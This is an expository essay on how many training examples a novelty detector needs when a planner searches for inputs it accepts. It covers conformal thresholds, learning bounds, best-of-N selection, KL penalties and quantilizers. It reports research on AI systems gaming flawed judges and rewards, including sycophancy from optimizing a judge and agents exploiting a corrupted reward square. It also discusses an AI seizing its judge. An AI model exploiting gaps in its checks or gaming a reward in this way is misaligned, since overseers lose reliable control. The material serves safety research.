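# How much data a novelty detector needs when a planner searches for inputs it accepts

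## What is a novelty detector, and how does a planner put it under pressure?

A novelty detector is a rule, learned by a computer mostly or wholly from ordinary examples, that accepts inputs resembling those examples and rejects the rest. Banks use novelty detectors to check card payments, and companies use them to check logins and network traffic. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) lists further uses in factory inspection, medical diagnosis and astronomy. Engineers train on ordinary data because they usually have little else. Frauds and faults are rare, seldom labelled, and so varied that past examples are a poor guide to future ones.

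The field has several names for unusual inputs, including anomalies, outliers and novelties. Some authors distinguish between them. If the ordinary data are pictures of cats, they call a dog an anomaly, a rare breed an outlier and a new breed a novelty. The methods for detecting them are essentially the same, and *Learning Acceptance Regions for Many Classes with Anomaly Detection* (2022) uses the terms interchangeably.

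Suppose engineers log the temperature of a pump's bearing a thousand times during normal running, and every reading falls between 41 and 62 degrees. A simple detector accepts any reading in that interval and rejects all others. The interval is the detector's acceptance region, the set of inputs it accepts. Rejecting a healthy bearing that reaches 64 degrees on a hot afternoon is a false alarm, and accepting a cracked bearing that runs at 55 degrees is a false acceptance. Widening the interval reduces false alarms but lets more faults through. The literature has no settled names for these errors. El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010), in *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, call a false alarm a false positive, while *One-Class Classification* (2013), a review of the field, calls it a false negative.

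The engineers can use ordinary data to estimate the detector's false alarm rate, but not its false acceptance rate. If they hold back two hundred readings, the share that the detector rejects is an estimate of its false alarm rate. *One-Class Classification* points out that estimating how many outsiders a detector will accept requires examples of outsiders, and that a test set with too few of them gives a misleading accuracy.

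Ruff and colleagues assume that ordinary inputs follow a distribution with density p⁺, and they call an input x anomalous when p⁺(x) ≤ τ, for some small threshold τ. The ideal acceptance region contains every input whose density is above τ. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training examples, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from another one. Neither definition refers to harm. Rarity can still be a useful warning, and *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that assigns negative value to novelty for that reason. But the warning can fail. A dog whose fur matches a cat's in texture and colour can be closer to that cat, pixel by pixel, than other breeds of cat are, and the cracked bearing at 55 degrees is in the middle of the ordinary range.

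### Counting examples

Sample complexity is the number of training examples that a learner needs to reach a stated error with a stated confidence. For example, the engineers might ask how many readings they must log to be 99% confident that the detector will err on fewer than one input in a hundred. They need the confidence figure because a random sample can, by chance, miss an ordinary part of the range.

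The answer depends on the concept class, which is the set of rules the learner was willing to consider. For the pump, this is the set of all temperature intervals. VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how rich a class is. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Intervals can label the temperatures 45 and 60 in all four ways, because some interval contains both, another contains neither, and others contain only 45 or only 60. They can't do this once 50 is added, because no interval contains 45 and 60 but leaves out 50. The same happens with any three temperatures, so the VC dimension of intervals is two. If the engineers instead allowed any finite list of temperatures as a rule, the class could label any number of points in any way, and its VC dimension would be infinite. A richer class is more likely to contain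 a good rule, but it also contains more bad rules that happen to fit the examples, so the learner needs more data to eliminate them.

An error rate is also an average over a distribution of inputs, so that distribution has to be specified. In the passive setting, test inputs come from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the detector. The usual sample complexity bounds assume this setting.

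### A boundary that is simple and narrow

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reached a closely related problem by asking how to safely tell a powerful AI system what to make. In *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on the former online encyclopedia Arbital, he proposes that the system learn a conservative concept, meaning a boundary around the positive examples that is simple and admits as little as possible.

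In his example, a teacher says yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19, and no to 4, 14 and 28. "All odd numbers" fits these answers, but it also admits −1 and 9^999, which are nothing like the examples. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" also fits and admits only nine numbers. "Primes from 3 to 19" is slightly more complicated and admits seven. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is the narrowest rule that fits, but it is not simple and accepts nothing new.

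In the article's main example, a system must make a burrito that is safe to eat after seeing five burritos and five other things. If it learns the simplest rule that separates the two groups, and none of the other things contained botulinum toxin, nothing in the examples would lead it to exclude the toxin. The designers can add a burrito laced with botulinum as a negative example, but then they also have to think of ricin, radioactive iodine and so on. A conservative concept relies on the positive examples instead. The five burritos all happened to be harmless, so a boundary that stays close to them should exclude poisons that nobody listed. The boundary must still accept a sixth burrito that is not a molecular copy of the other five.

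Yudkowsky adds that the boundary has to enclose burritos rather than pictures of burritos, because a poisoned burrito and a wholesome one can look identical to a camera. Similarly, no temperature interval will catch a crack in the pump that leaves the temperature unchanged.

It is also unclear what counts as staying close to the examples. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) illustrates the problem with an invented word, "saferous", which means safe while some condition E holds and dangerous otherwise. If E held throughout training, every safe example was also saferous, so the data fit both concepts equally well. A conservative learner could refuse to act once E stops holding, but countless other conditions also hold throughout any training run, such as the calendar year, and a learner that required all of them would never accept anything again. The learner therefore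 needs some prior judgment, from outside the examples, about which conditions matter.

Christiano (2016), an alignment researcher commenting on the proposal, doubted that it needed separate work. He saw little hope of a system generalizing "burrito" correctly from samples alone. But he argued that if the designers have a judge, meaning a process they can run to decide whether something is a burrito, then a system that can learn the idea "definitely a burrito" will earn a high reward by making those, so ordinary learning would already produce caution. Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a judge that the system could not seize and that would catch poisons its builders had never heard of. Christiano answered that the judge only needs to be somewhat stronger than the cook, and that a judge inspecting one burrito in a hundred can use fifty times the cook's resources. He also called finding a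 winning strategy for the judge the biggest open problem in his approach. His version changes what data has to be counted because, unlike a fixed training set, a judge that remains available supplies new labels for whatever the system produces.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) suggests that one could define the conservative concept as the set of instances that are unambiguously positive given the data. KWIK ("Knows What It Knows"), a framework from learning theory, makes this precise. The learner keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible and classifies an input only when all of them agree. Otherwise it outputs a special symbol for "ambiguous", and a person supplies the label. The theory limits how often this can happen, usually to a polynomial in the dimension of the hypothesis space.

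Their illustration is an old story about a neural network that seemed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones but had learned to detect brightness, because all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days. A KWIK learner that held both hypotheses, tank type and brightness, would ask about a bright photograph of an American tank. Asking more questions would not have been enough if the learner had already settled on brightness. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* describes such a learner, which queries the user about pixel fields of middling brightness. The user labels them all "not tanks", and the learner ends up with a very exact brightness threshold instead of the concept of a tank.

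KWIK's guarantee holds only if one of the hypotheses is correct, an assumption known as realizability, and in 2016 efficient algorithms existed only for simple classes such as small finite sets of hypotheses. However, the guarantee doesn't require test inputs to be drawn independently from one distribution. Taylor and colleagues explain why that matters with a sequel to the tank story, in which the Soviets learn that the classifier is in use and start disguising their tanks.

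### When the inputs come from a search

Spam filtering was an early case of this problem. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) observed that essentially all data-mining algorithms assume that the process generating the data is independent of what the data miner does. Spammers broke this assumption by padding their messages with innocent words. Dalvi and colleagues argue that methods for data that drift over time don't solve the problem, because they allow the distribution to change but not in a way that depends on the classifier.

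A planner, which searches over inputs, designs or plans for one that scores well on its objective and that the detector accepts, breaks the assumption in the same way. Suppose a planner runs the pump and is told to maximize flow while keeping the bearing between 41 and 62 degrees. Under the old routine, a harmful setting inside that interval came up only by chance. The planner compares thousands of settings and keeps the one with the most flow. If that setting holds the bearing at 61.9 degrees but shakes the pump off its mounts, the planner will choose it every time, however rare it was before. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Taylor and colleagues quote, explains more generally that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, optimizing it often drives the others to extreme values.

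*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) deals with ordinary design problems, where no one is trying to fool the model. An optimizer searches for inputs that raise a learned estimate of quality, and it is likely to land on inputs whose estimated quality is too high. The paper's remedy is to look for such inputs during training and lower their estimates. If training lowers them too much, however, the optimizer cannot leave the dataset at all.

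Taylor and colleagues trace the same failure to the training set. A system trained on 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects may, when asked for a screwdriver, produce a tiny one, because tiny ones are cheaper and easier to make. The negative examples in training should resemble those the classifier will be given later, but a search for high scores reaches edge cases, which the training set often lacks. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* stresses that this failure is systematic, because the top-scoring solution tends to lie at an extreme of the space, where a random pick usually would not. If the designers forbid that extreme, the new maximum is likely to be another extreme.

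The conservative concept faces this pressure too, as Yudkowsky admits in the article that proposes it. Even a simple and narrow boundary may contain a few dangerous instances, and a strong enough search for the best instance inside it might find one. He allows that conservatism may be a simple enough notion to have no loopholes. He also sketches two safeguards. The system could flag unusual steps and refer them to a person, or the definition of "conservative" could exclude anything that is the only accepted instance with some special property the search was after. The second idea runs into a difficulty, because every event an AI plans is special in at least one respect, which is that the AI planned it.

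This argument describes what could happen but gives no numbers. How much danger remains inside the boundary, and how quickly more examples would remove it, depends a good deal on the planner.

### Knowledge, reach and aims

Security researchers have long described attackers in terms that also apply to planners. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes attackers by their goal, knowledge and capability, and the US standards agency, NIST (2025), uses nearly the same division.

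The planner may know everything about the detector, almost nothing, or something in between. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the training data, the architecture and the settings. In a black-box attack, it may be able to do little more than submit inputs and see the verdicts. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called perfect knowledge of the classifier an unrealistic assumption and studied how an attacker could learn enough from queries instead. Keeping the detector secret is still weak protection, because attackers can gather similar data, train a substitute classifier and search against that, as Biggio and Roli describe.

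The attacker's knowledge of the model also determines whether the defender can fall back on collecting more examples. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model amounts to a distribution over inputs, which the defender can sample from to retrain. If the attack depends on the model's parameters, there is no fixed distribution to sample from.

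El-Yaniv and Nisenson model this as a game. The learner picks a rejection rule with a false alarm rate of at most δ, and the adversary picks a distribution of intruders from a permitted set. The learner wants the best guarantee against whichever distribution is worst for it. They first assume that the learner knows the ordinary distribution exactly, as if it had unlimited examples. Even then, the learner can sometimes do better by rejecting inputs with carefully chosen probabilities than by using any fixed boundary between accepted and rejected inputs.

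The planner's reach is the set of inputs it can produce. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five cases:

- a change to a given input that no human could notice;
- any change to a given input that preserves its content;
- any input that looks real to a human;
- any input that carries a required payload, such as a program that still does its job;
- any input whatever.

Much of the theory of robust learning and many attacks on real detectors concern small changes to a given input. A planner that writes whole designs can choose from a far wider range of inputs, though physics can still restrict its choices. For example, the pump's planner sets valves and speeds, and can change the temperature only by adjusting them.

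Finally, a planner wants something besides acceptance. Dalvi and colleagues define the spammer's payoff as the value of getting a message through minus the cost of altering it, so a spammer disguises a message only when the cheapest disguise costs less than success is worth. He also won't edit the message so heavily that it no longer sells anything. Such aims shrink the part of the acceptance region that is useful to the planner and determine which of the detector's mistakes the planner will find. For example, a planner that has to make burritos cheaply gains nothing by adding botulinum toxin, but it may gain a lot from a cheap filler that none of the sample burritos contained.

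## How many examples are enough when nothing is searching for gaps?

In the passive setting, controlling false alarms takes little data. Most detectors score how strange each input looks and reject it if the score is above a threshold. Engineers can set that threshold with ordinary examples kept out of training. If they score n of these examples and set the threshold at the highest score, a new ordinary input raises a false alarm only if it scores higher than all n. All n + 1 scores come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 1/(n + 1), or less if ties are possible. With 99 held-out examples, that is 1%.

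Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, stress that this 1% is an average over all the held-out sets the engineers might have drawn. A company has only one such set, and its detector's false alarm rate will exceed 1% if none of the n examples came from the strangest 1% of ordinary inputs. This happens with probability 0.99^n, which is 37% for 99 examples. To be 95% confident of a rate of 1% or less, the engineers need 299 examples, the smallest n for which 0.99^n is below 0.05.

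Nuclear engineers use the same calculation to decide how many simulations to run. Hallee and Metzroth (2017) list 299 runs for a limit that lies above the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, and 59 runs for the 95th percentile. They also found that such limits tend to be too high. For a quantity whose 95th percentile is 1.645, the highest of 59 runs gave a limit of 2.313, while the second-highest of 93 runs gave 2.115 with the same confidence. A detector whose threshold is too high accepts more faults, so extra examples are useful even after the false alarm rate is acceptable.

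Lower target false alarm rates require more held-out examples to meet reliably. Bates and colleagues calculate that with 100 examples and a target of 10%, the true rate has a fair chance of exceeding 15%. With 1,600 examples, it is very unlikely to exceed even 12%. But if the target is 1%, a true rate above 1.5% is still quite possible with 1,600 examples, because only about 16 of them lie beyond the threshold.

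None of these numbers depends on how many measurements describe an input. The detector reduces each input, whether a temperature or a million-pixel image, to a single score, and the calculation uses only the order of the scores. It therefore works equally well when the score is useless. A detector that scored its inputs at random would meet the 1% target and also accept 99% of faults. *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression* (2025) similarly points out that a prediction set, a range meant to contain an unknown answer, always meets the requirement if it includes every possible answer.

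The guarantee assumes that the held-out set contains only ordinary examples, as *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) points out. The verdicts on new inputs are also not independent, because they all rely on the same held-out set. Bates and colleagues show that this dependence can make a standard test of whether a large batch contains any outliers unreliable. If the batch is three times the size of the held-out set, a test designed to raise false alarms 5% of the time raises them 20.5% of the time.

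### Choosing a rule from labelled examples

Suppose now that the sample includes faults as well as ordinary inputs, all correctly labelled, and that some rule in the concept class H makes no mistakes. The learner picks any rule that fits all m examples. Call a rule bad if it errs on at least a share ε of inputs. A bad rule labels one random example correctly with probability at most 1 − ε, and all m of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits the whole sample is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ, the risk of failure that the engineers will tolerate, gives

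m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

If the pump's sensor reports tenths of a degree from 0 to 100, there are 501,501 possible intervals. To be 99% confident of erring on fewer than one input in a hundred, the engineers need 1,774 labelled readings. A sensor ten times finer would allow about 50 million intervals but require only 2,234 readings, because the number of readings needed grows with the logarithm of the number of intervals.

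With a perfectly precise sensor, there are infinitely many intervals, so this bound is infinite. But many intervals give the same labels to a finite sample. Intervals can label m distinct readings in only m(m + 1)/2 + 1 of the 2^m possible ways. For a class of VC dimension V, the number of labellings grows no faster than roughly m^V. The standard bound therefore replaces ln|H| with a term proportional to V ln(1/ε), and m is of the order of (V ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε.

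Both bounds count false alarms and false acceptances together, which can hide a bad detector. If one reading in a thousand is a fault, a rule that accepts everything errs on 0.1% of inputs and meets the 1% standard. To ensure the detector accepts fewer than 1% of faults, the engineers would have to set ε at one in 100,000. By the same formula, they would then need about 1.8 million readings.

With ordinary examples alone, no sample size is enough. In the proof, a sample eliminates a bad rule when it contains an input the rule gets wrong. A rule that accepts too much is wrong only on inputs it should reject, and an ordinary sample contains none. After a million readings between 41 and 62 degrees, a rule that accepts everything from 0 to 100 still fits them all. Without labelled faults, the learner must either have some other reason to prefer narrow rules or accept only inputs that every rule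 consistent with the examples accepts.

### What a tight region costs

*Learning Minimum Volume Sets* (Scott and Nowak, 2006) describes a learner that looks for the smallest region containing a chosen share of ordinary inputs, say 95%. Size usually means volume, which amounts to assuming that outsiders are spread evenly across the space. If they were, and the space were bounded, the region's share of the total volume would be its false acceptance rate.

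When the concept class is fixed, Scott and Nowak's learner discards every region whose share of the sample is more than a tolerance φ below the required share, then picks the smallest of the rest. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen region is no larger than the smallest region in the class that contains the required share of the distribution, and its own share of the distribution falls short by at most 2φ. For a finite class H and n examples, φ is the square root of (ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/(2n). For the pump's 501,501 intervals, keeping the shortfall under 1% with 99% confidence takes about 370,000 readings.

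That is about 200 times the 1,774 labelled readings above. When the class contains a perfect rule, a single mistake is enough to eliminate a bad one. Here the learner has to estimate what share of ordinary inputs each region contains, and the error in that estimate shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. Halving the permitted shortfall therefore quadruples the number of examples needed.

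A fixed class may also contain nothing close to the best region, so Scott and Nowak study classes that grow with the sample. They define the error as the excess volume plus the missing share of ordinary inputs. To obtain a rate, they assume that the ordinary density is bounded and that the best region's boundary is not too crinkled. If a grid cuts each side of a d-dimensional space into k parts, the boundary may pass through at most a constant times k^(d−1) of the k^d cells. Their learner builds its region from boxes made by repeatedly halving the space, one axis at a time. Its expected error is at most a constant times (log n/n)^(1/d).

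A rough count explains the exponent. In a grid with k parts to a side, the cells on the boundary have a combined volume of about 1/k, so an error of 0.1 requires a k of about 10. Such a grid has 100 cells in two dimensions and ten billion in ten dimensions, and the learner needs data to judge them. Setting (log n/n)^(1/10) equal to 0.1 gives n = 10^10 × log n, or about 260 billion examples, ignoring constants. The same calculation in two dimensions gives about 650.

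A better algorithm would not help much, since the best possible rate under these assumptions is n^(−1/d), which removes only the logarithm. The rate improves much more if the data is simpler. For example, if the density varies along only two of the ten dimensions, Scott and Nowak's learner achieves the two-dimensional rate, and the user doesn't have to specify which two.

Rigollet and Vert (2009), in *Optimal rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets*, fix a density λ instead of a share. They estimate the ordinary density from the sample and accept every input where the estimate is above λ. Their rates depend on how smooth the density is near λ, measured by a number β, and on how quickly it passes through λ. For the latter, they assume that the region where the density is within ε of λ, but not equal to it, has volume at most a constant times ε^γ.

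Intervals where the density is flat at exactly λ need separate treatment. Suppose the density is 1/2 across an interval and λ is also 1/2. The true region excludes that interval, but slightly overestimating the density there would make the detector accept all of it. Rigollet and Vert handle this by setting the threshold slightly above λ.

The number of examples needed also depends on how one measures error. One measure is the volume of the region where the learned and true sets disagree, which shrinks as (n/log n)^(−γβ/(2β+d)). The other weights each mistaken point by the gap between its density and λ, so mistakes where the density is close to λ count for little. This weighted error shrinks faster, as n^(−(1+γ)β/(2β+d)). In ten dimensions, with β = γ = 1 and ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about a million examples with the weighted measure and more than a trillion with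 the unweighted one. Rigollet and Vert prove that, for densities of this kind, no method can improve on either rate in the worst case.

Engineers often use a one-class support vector machine, which fits a flexible boundary around the examples. El-Yaniv and Nisenson note that it can guarantee a false alarm rate but not a region close to the minimum volume. Thomas, Feuillard and Gramfort (2015), in *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation*, tested it on simulated data from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. When they used the machine's own parameter to set the share of points inside the boundary, no choice of smoothing gave a good approximation of the smallest region containing 95% of the distribution. The approximation was better when they trained the machine on part of the data and set the threshold on the rest.

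They still had to choose the amount of smoothing, which required measuring the region's volume. They scattered random points in a box around the data and counted how many landed in the region. In high dimensions almost none do, so they recommend measuring volume this way only up to about ten dimensions. Beyond that, engineers would struggle even to check how tightly their detector fits the data.

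### Settling for a simpler shape

A learner needs far fewer examples if its region is compared only with simple shapes. Comparing it with every shape would not work, because a finite list of points has zero volume and can cover the whole sample while missing every future input. Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions*, compare their region with the smallest ball that contains slightly more than the required share of ordinary inputs. They assume nothing about the density and need on the order of d²/s² examples, where d is the number of dimensions and s is the difference in share. For ten dimensions and a difference of 0.1, that is about 10,000 examples, ignoring constants. However, the best ball may be much larger than the best region.

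Computation is then the harder problem, because finding the smallest ball that contains a given fraction of a set of points is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Gao and colleagues avoid this by allowing the answer to be an ellipsoid. Their algorithm shrinks the data along the directions in which they vary most, finds a ball centred on the mean of the transformed points, and reverses the shrinking. If the answer had to be a ball, no efficient algorithm could come as close to the minimum volume unless P = NP.

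The ellipsoid's volume can be roughly e^√d times the best ball's, leaving out constants and smaller terms. For earlier methods, the factor was about e^(d/log d). In 100 dimensions, e^√d is about 22,000. This is a modest error in width, equivalent to making the ball's radius about a tenth too large. But if outsiders were spread evenly across the space, the detector would accept about 22,000 times as many of them as the best ball would.

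A ball is also a poor fit when measurements rise and fall together, as a pump's speed and temperature might. *Learning Confidence Ellipsoids and Applications to Robust Subspace Recovery* (Gao, Shan and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient algorithm for fitting an ellipsoid instead, and compares its result with the best ellipsoid whose longest axis is at most a known multiple of its shortest. The algorithm can get closer to the minimum volume by leaving out more ordinary inputs. For example, if the best ellipsoid misses 1% of them, the algorithm's might miss about 10%, ignoring constant factors, but fit much more tightly. Without a limit on how elongated the ellipsoid can be, it is NP-hard even to tell whether the smallest one has zero volume.

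### What the guarantees average over

The false alarm rate is an average over ordinary inputs, and the 1/(n + 1) figure is also an average over held-out sets. The bounds for labelled examples average over the mixture of ordinary inputs and faults that produced the sample. Volume is an average over the whole space that weights every part equally.

*Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes prediction sets for inputs whose distribution has changed in a known way. The sets are optimal in average coverage and volume, but this doesn't guarantee coverage for any particular kind of input. If there is no limit to how many times more likely some inputs have become, and the possible answers are unbounded, any finite sample leaves some chance that the set will have infinite volume.

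Suppose the pump has ten adjustable settings, and the detector accepts a region of harmful combinations that fills one-millionth of the space. This region adds only one-millionth to the excess volume, and it causes no false alarms because the detector accepts everything in it. It could also be a long, thin spike that reaches far beyond the true boundary, because limiting the excess volume does not limit the greatest distance between the learned boundary and the true one.

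## How does the number of examples grow with the amount of search?

If the pump runs at one setting chosen at random, a harmful region that fills one-millionth of the space is a negligible risk. But if a planner tries a million random settings, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them lies in that region. The planner will then choose a harmful setting if it scores that setting above the others, even if it has no information about the region.

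Suppose a planner draws N independent proposals from a distribution P, and let ε be the chance that any given proposal is one the detector should reject but accepts. The chance of at least one false acceptance is then 1 − (1 − ε)^N. If ε is 1%, that is about 10% for ten proposals, 63% for a hundred and more than 99.99% for a thousand. The chance is at most Nε, and is close to Nε when Nε is small.

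A false acceptance matters only if the planner picks it. If false acceptances score no better than the good proposals, the planner picks one about as often as it would by choosing at random among the accepted proposals. If they outscore everything else, the planner picks one whenever the proposals include one. The limit of Nε holds for any objective, and engineers who can't tell which false acceptances their planner's objective favours have to design for it.

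The argument also covers planners that do more than draw and compare. Let Q be the distribution of the planner's final choice, and suppose the density ratio Q(x)/P(x) is at most k at every input x. Then the planner is at most k times as likely as a random proposal to land in any given set of inputs, including the set the detector falsely accepts, so the planner's chance of a false acceptance is at most kε. For a planner that picks the best of N proposals, k is at most N, because it can choose x only if at least one of the N draws was x, which has probability at most N × P(x).

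### From proposals to examples

For a finite concept class, the passive bound was (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε labelled examples. To keep the planner's total risk below r, the engineers need ε = r/k, so the bound becomes

m = k(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/r.

Suppose the class contains 2^20 rules, about a million, and the engineers want to be 99% confident that the risk is at most 1%.

| Highest density ratio (k) | Required ε | Labelled examples |
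|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0.01 | about 1,850 |
| 100 | 10^−4 | about 185,000 |
| 10,000 | 10^−6 | about 18.5 million |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−8 | about 1.85 billion |

The number of examples grows in proportion to the amount of search, and a better proof would not remove this growth in general. The probability that none of m examples falls in a region of probability ε is (1 − ε)^m. If ε is 10^−8, a hundred million examples miss the region 37% of the time. A learner with no examples from the region can reject it only because of its prior assumptions or what the other examples imply.

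The calculation assumes that some rule in the class makes no mistakes, and that the detector's verdicts don't influence later proposals. N must include every proposal made while the detector is in use, so for a thousand tasks with a thousand proposals each, N is one million.

Above all, the labelled examples have to come from P, the distribution the planner's proposals are drawn from, and readings logged during the pump's normal running do not. If some settings are 50 times as common among the proposals as in the log, the engineers may need 50 times as many readings. If the planner proposes settings that were never used in normal running, more readings from the log may not help at all.

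Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, studied language models trained to score highly with a cheap automatic judge, which developers first correct using a small number of expert labels. They measured how much the source of those labels matters. The loss from the judge's remaining errors depends on its error on the distribution that supplied the labels, multiplied by the largest density ratio between that distribution and the models that training might produce.

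In the paper's simplified case, a model produces one of K bad outputs with total probability b, and the judge wrongly prefers those outputs. Finding all K takes about (K/b) log K labels if the labelled outputs come from the model itself, but only about K log K if they come from a distribution the paper calls the envelope. The envelope weights each output by the highest probability that a trained model could give it under any plausible version of the judge.

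Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this with a language model that answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer. The judge rewarded agreement with the user, and optimizing against the uncorrected judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on the model's own answers, but it was 2.1% after the same number of labels on answers from the envelope. Labelling all 116 possible answers took more than 14,000 draws from the model but about 450 from the envelope. However, developers must assume a limit on how wrong the judge can be to construct the envelope, and the researchers concede that developers usually can't verify that limit.

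*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies a graded score instead of a verdict. A language model writes N responses, and the system returns the one that an imperfect scorer rates highest. If the scorer's average squared error on the model's responses is e², the loss from its errors can grow as √N × e. For example, suppose the scorer is accurate except on one response in N, which it overrates by √N × e. Its average squared error is then e², and N draws include such a response about 63% of the time.

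More draws also make it more likely that at least one response is very good, so quality can rise with N before it falls. Huang and colleagues observed this on a set of grade-school maths problems. Their method chooses a response at random instead of picking the top one, with weights that keep the density ratio below a limit the designers set. With that limit fixed, the guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows.

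### When there is no N to count

Suppose the pump has ten dials with 1,000 positions each, and exactly one of the 10^30 combinations is harmful but accepted. A million random proposals would include it with probability 10^−24. But if the flow increases whenever a dial moves closer to its position in that combination, the planner can tune one dial at a time and reach the harmful combination within 10,000 trials. If the engineers took N to be 10,000, they would calculate a risk of 10^−26, but the planner is certain to reach the combination, so the true density ratio is 10^30.

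Gradient search calculates how a small change to each setting would affect the score, then changes all the settings at once in the direction that raises the score. Reasoning may need only one trial. For example, an engineer who knows the speed at which a pump resonates can choose that speed directly. In a continuous space, a planner that always picks the same input has an infinite density ratio, because the chance of drawing exactly that input at random is zero.

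Developers who train language models often use a softer limit, which penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the new model's outputs. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites a proof that picking the best of N proposals gives a divergence of at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 12.8 when N is one million.

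The converse fails because an average can be modest even when some ratios are enormous. If a random proposal hits a flaw with probability 10^−100, a million proposals include it with probability at most 10^−94, but a planner with a divergence of 12.8 could choose it more than 5% of the time. A KL penalty therefore can't replace k in the table.

Wahi also considers systems that improve by rewriting their own prompts. Limiting the length of a prompt makes the number of possible prompts finite, but it does not usefully bound the divergence, because a single line of instructions can change a model's behaviour substantially.

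### Capping the ratio on purpose

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent with a built-in cap on optimization, which she called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the agent starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share q.

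Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the formula. If D(a) is the base probability of action a, the quantilizer's probability is

Q(a) = D(a)/q

for actions above the cut-off and zero for those below it. The action at the cut-off gets whatever probability is left. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so k = 1/q. If q is 1%, the expected value of any cost that is never negative is at most 100 times what it would be under the base distribution.

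No agent can get higher expected utility under the same cap, because the best strategy is to give the top-ranked action its full allowance of D(a)/q, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

A quantilizer with q = 1% needs the 185,000 examples in the table's second row, if they come from its base distribution. The engineers don't have to know anything about its objective or intelligence. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says the appeal of quantilizers is that you can specify a safe class of actions without trusting any single action in it, but adds that the approach "leaves a lot to be desired".

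The cap limits good choices as much as bad ones. If the base distribution produces a brilliant plan once in a billion draws, a 1% quantilizer will choose it at most once in ten million. The guarantee also depends on how safe the base distribution is. If one base action in a hundred is a disaster, a 1% quantilizer may choose a disaster every time.

MIRI reports that Taylor found quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One difficulty is that density ratios multiply across steps, so an agent that quantilizes each step of a ten-step plan with q = 10% can make a complete plan 10^10 times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this but requires the agent to rank whole plans.

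Carey shows that the guarantee can also fail when the stated objective leaves out benefits as well as costs. The base actions may be acceptable on average only because a few excellent ones make up for some terrible ones, and the quantilizer may select the terrible ones without the excellent ones. If the hidden benefits have no limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee, whereas an agent that imitates the base distribution still has one.

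Carey tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a simulated robot that was supposed to hop forward earned points for leaning forward. Agents that maximized the flawed score did badly on the true score in all three games, and the quantilizers did better. In the hopping game, a 1% quantilizer also did much better than an agent that imitated human players. In the other two, imitation did somewhat better than quantilizing. Pinball was one of those two, and it was the only game in which the guarantee applied. However, the guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, and these agents had to learn from recorded games. The top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is about four games.

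A simpler test in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) used a grid where one square displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, while the goal squares were worth 0.9. Over a million steps, an ordinary reinforcement learner spent almost all its time on the worthless square. A quantilizing agent collected about as much displayed reward but much more true reward, though its results varied more.

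### Limiting the distance instead of the volume

The bounds so far multiply an average error by the amount of search. A bound on the detector's worst error doesn't need that factor. The Hausdorff distance between two regions is the greatest distance from any point in either region to the nearest point of the other. If the learned region is within a Hausdorff distance s of the true one, every input the detector accepts is within s of the true region, however much the planner searches. This is useful if harm grows gradually beyond the boundary, as it might with a bearing's temperature.

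A small excess volume can still include a long, thin spike. In ten dimensions, a spike half a unit long and 0.01 units wide in the other nine directions has a volume of 5 × 10^−19. If it sticks straight out of the true region, the Hausdorff distance is about half a unit.

Proving how quickly the Hausdorff distance shrinks requires assumptions about the shape of the true region. Rigollet and Vert mention an earlier analysis that proved, under very general assumptions, that the distance shrinks to zero but could not give a rate. Rodríguez-Casal and Saavedra-Nieves (2019), in *Minimax Hausdorff estimation of density level sets*, obtain a rate by assuming that the density is smooth and has a minimum slope near the threshold. A ball of some fixed radius can then roll along the whole boundary, inside and outside, which rules out thin spikes and cracks in the true region.

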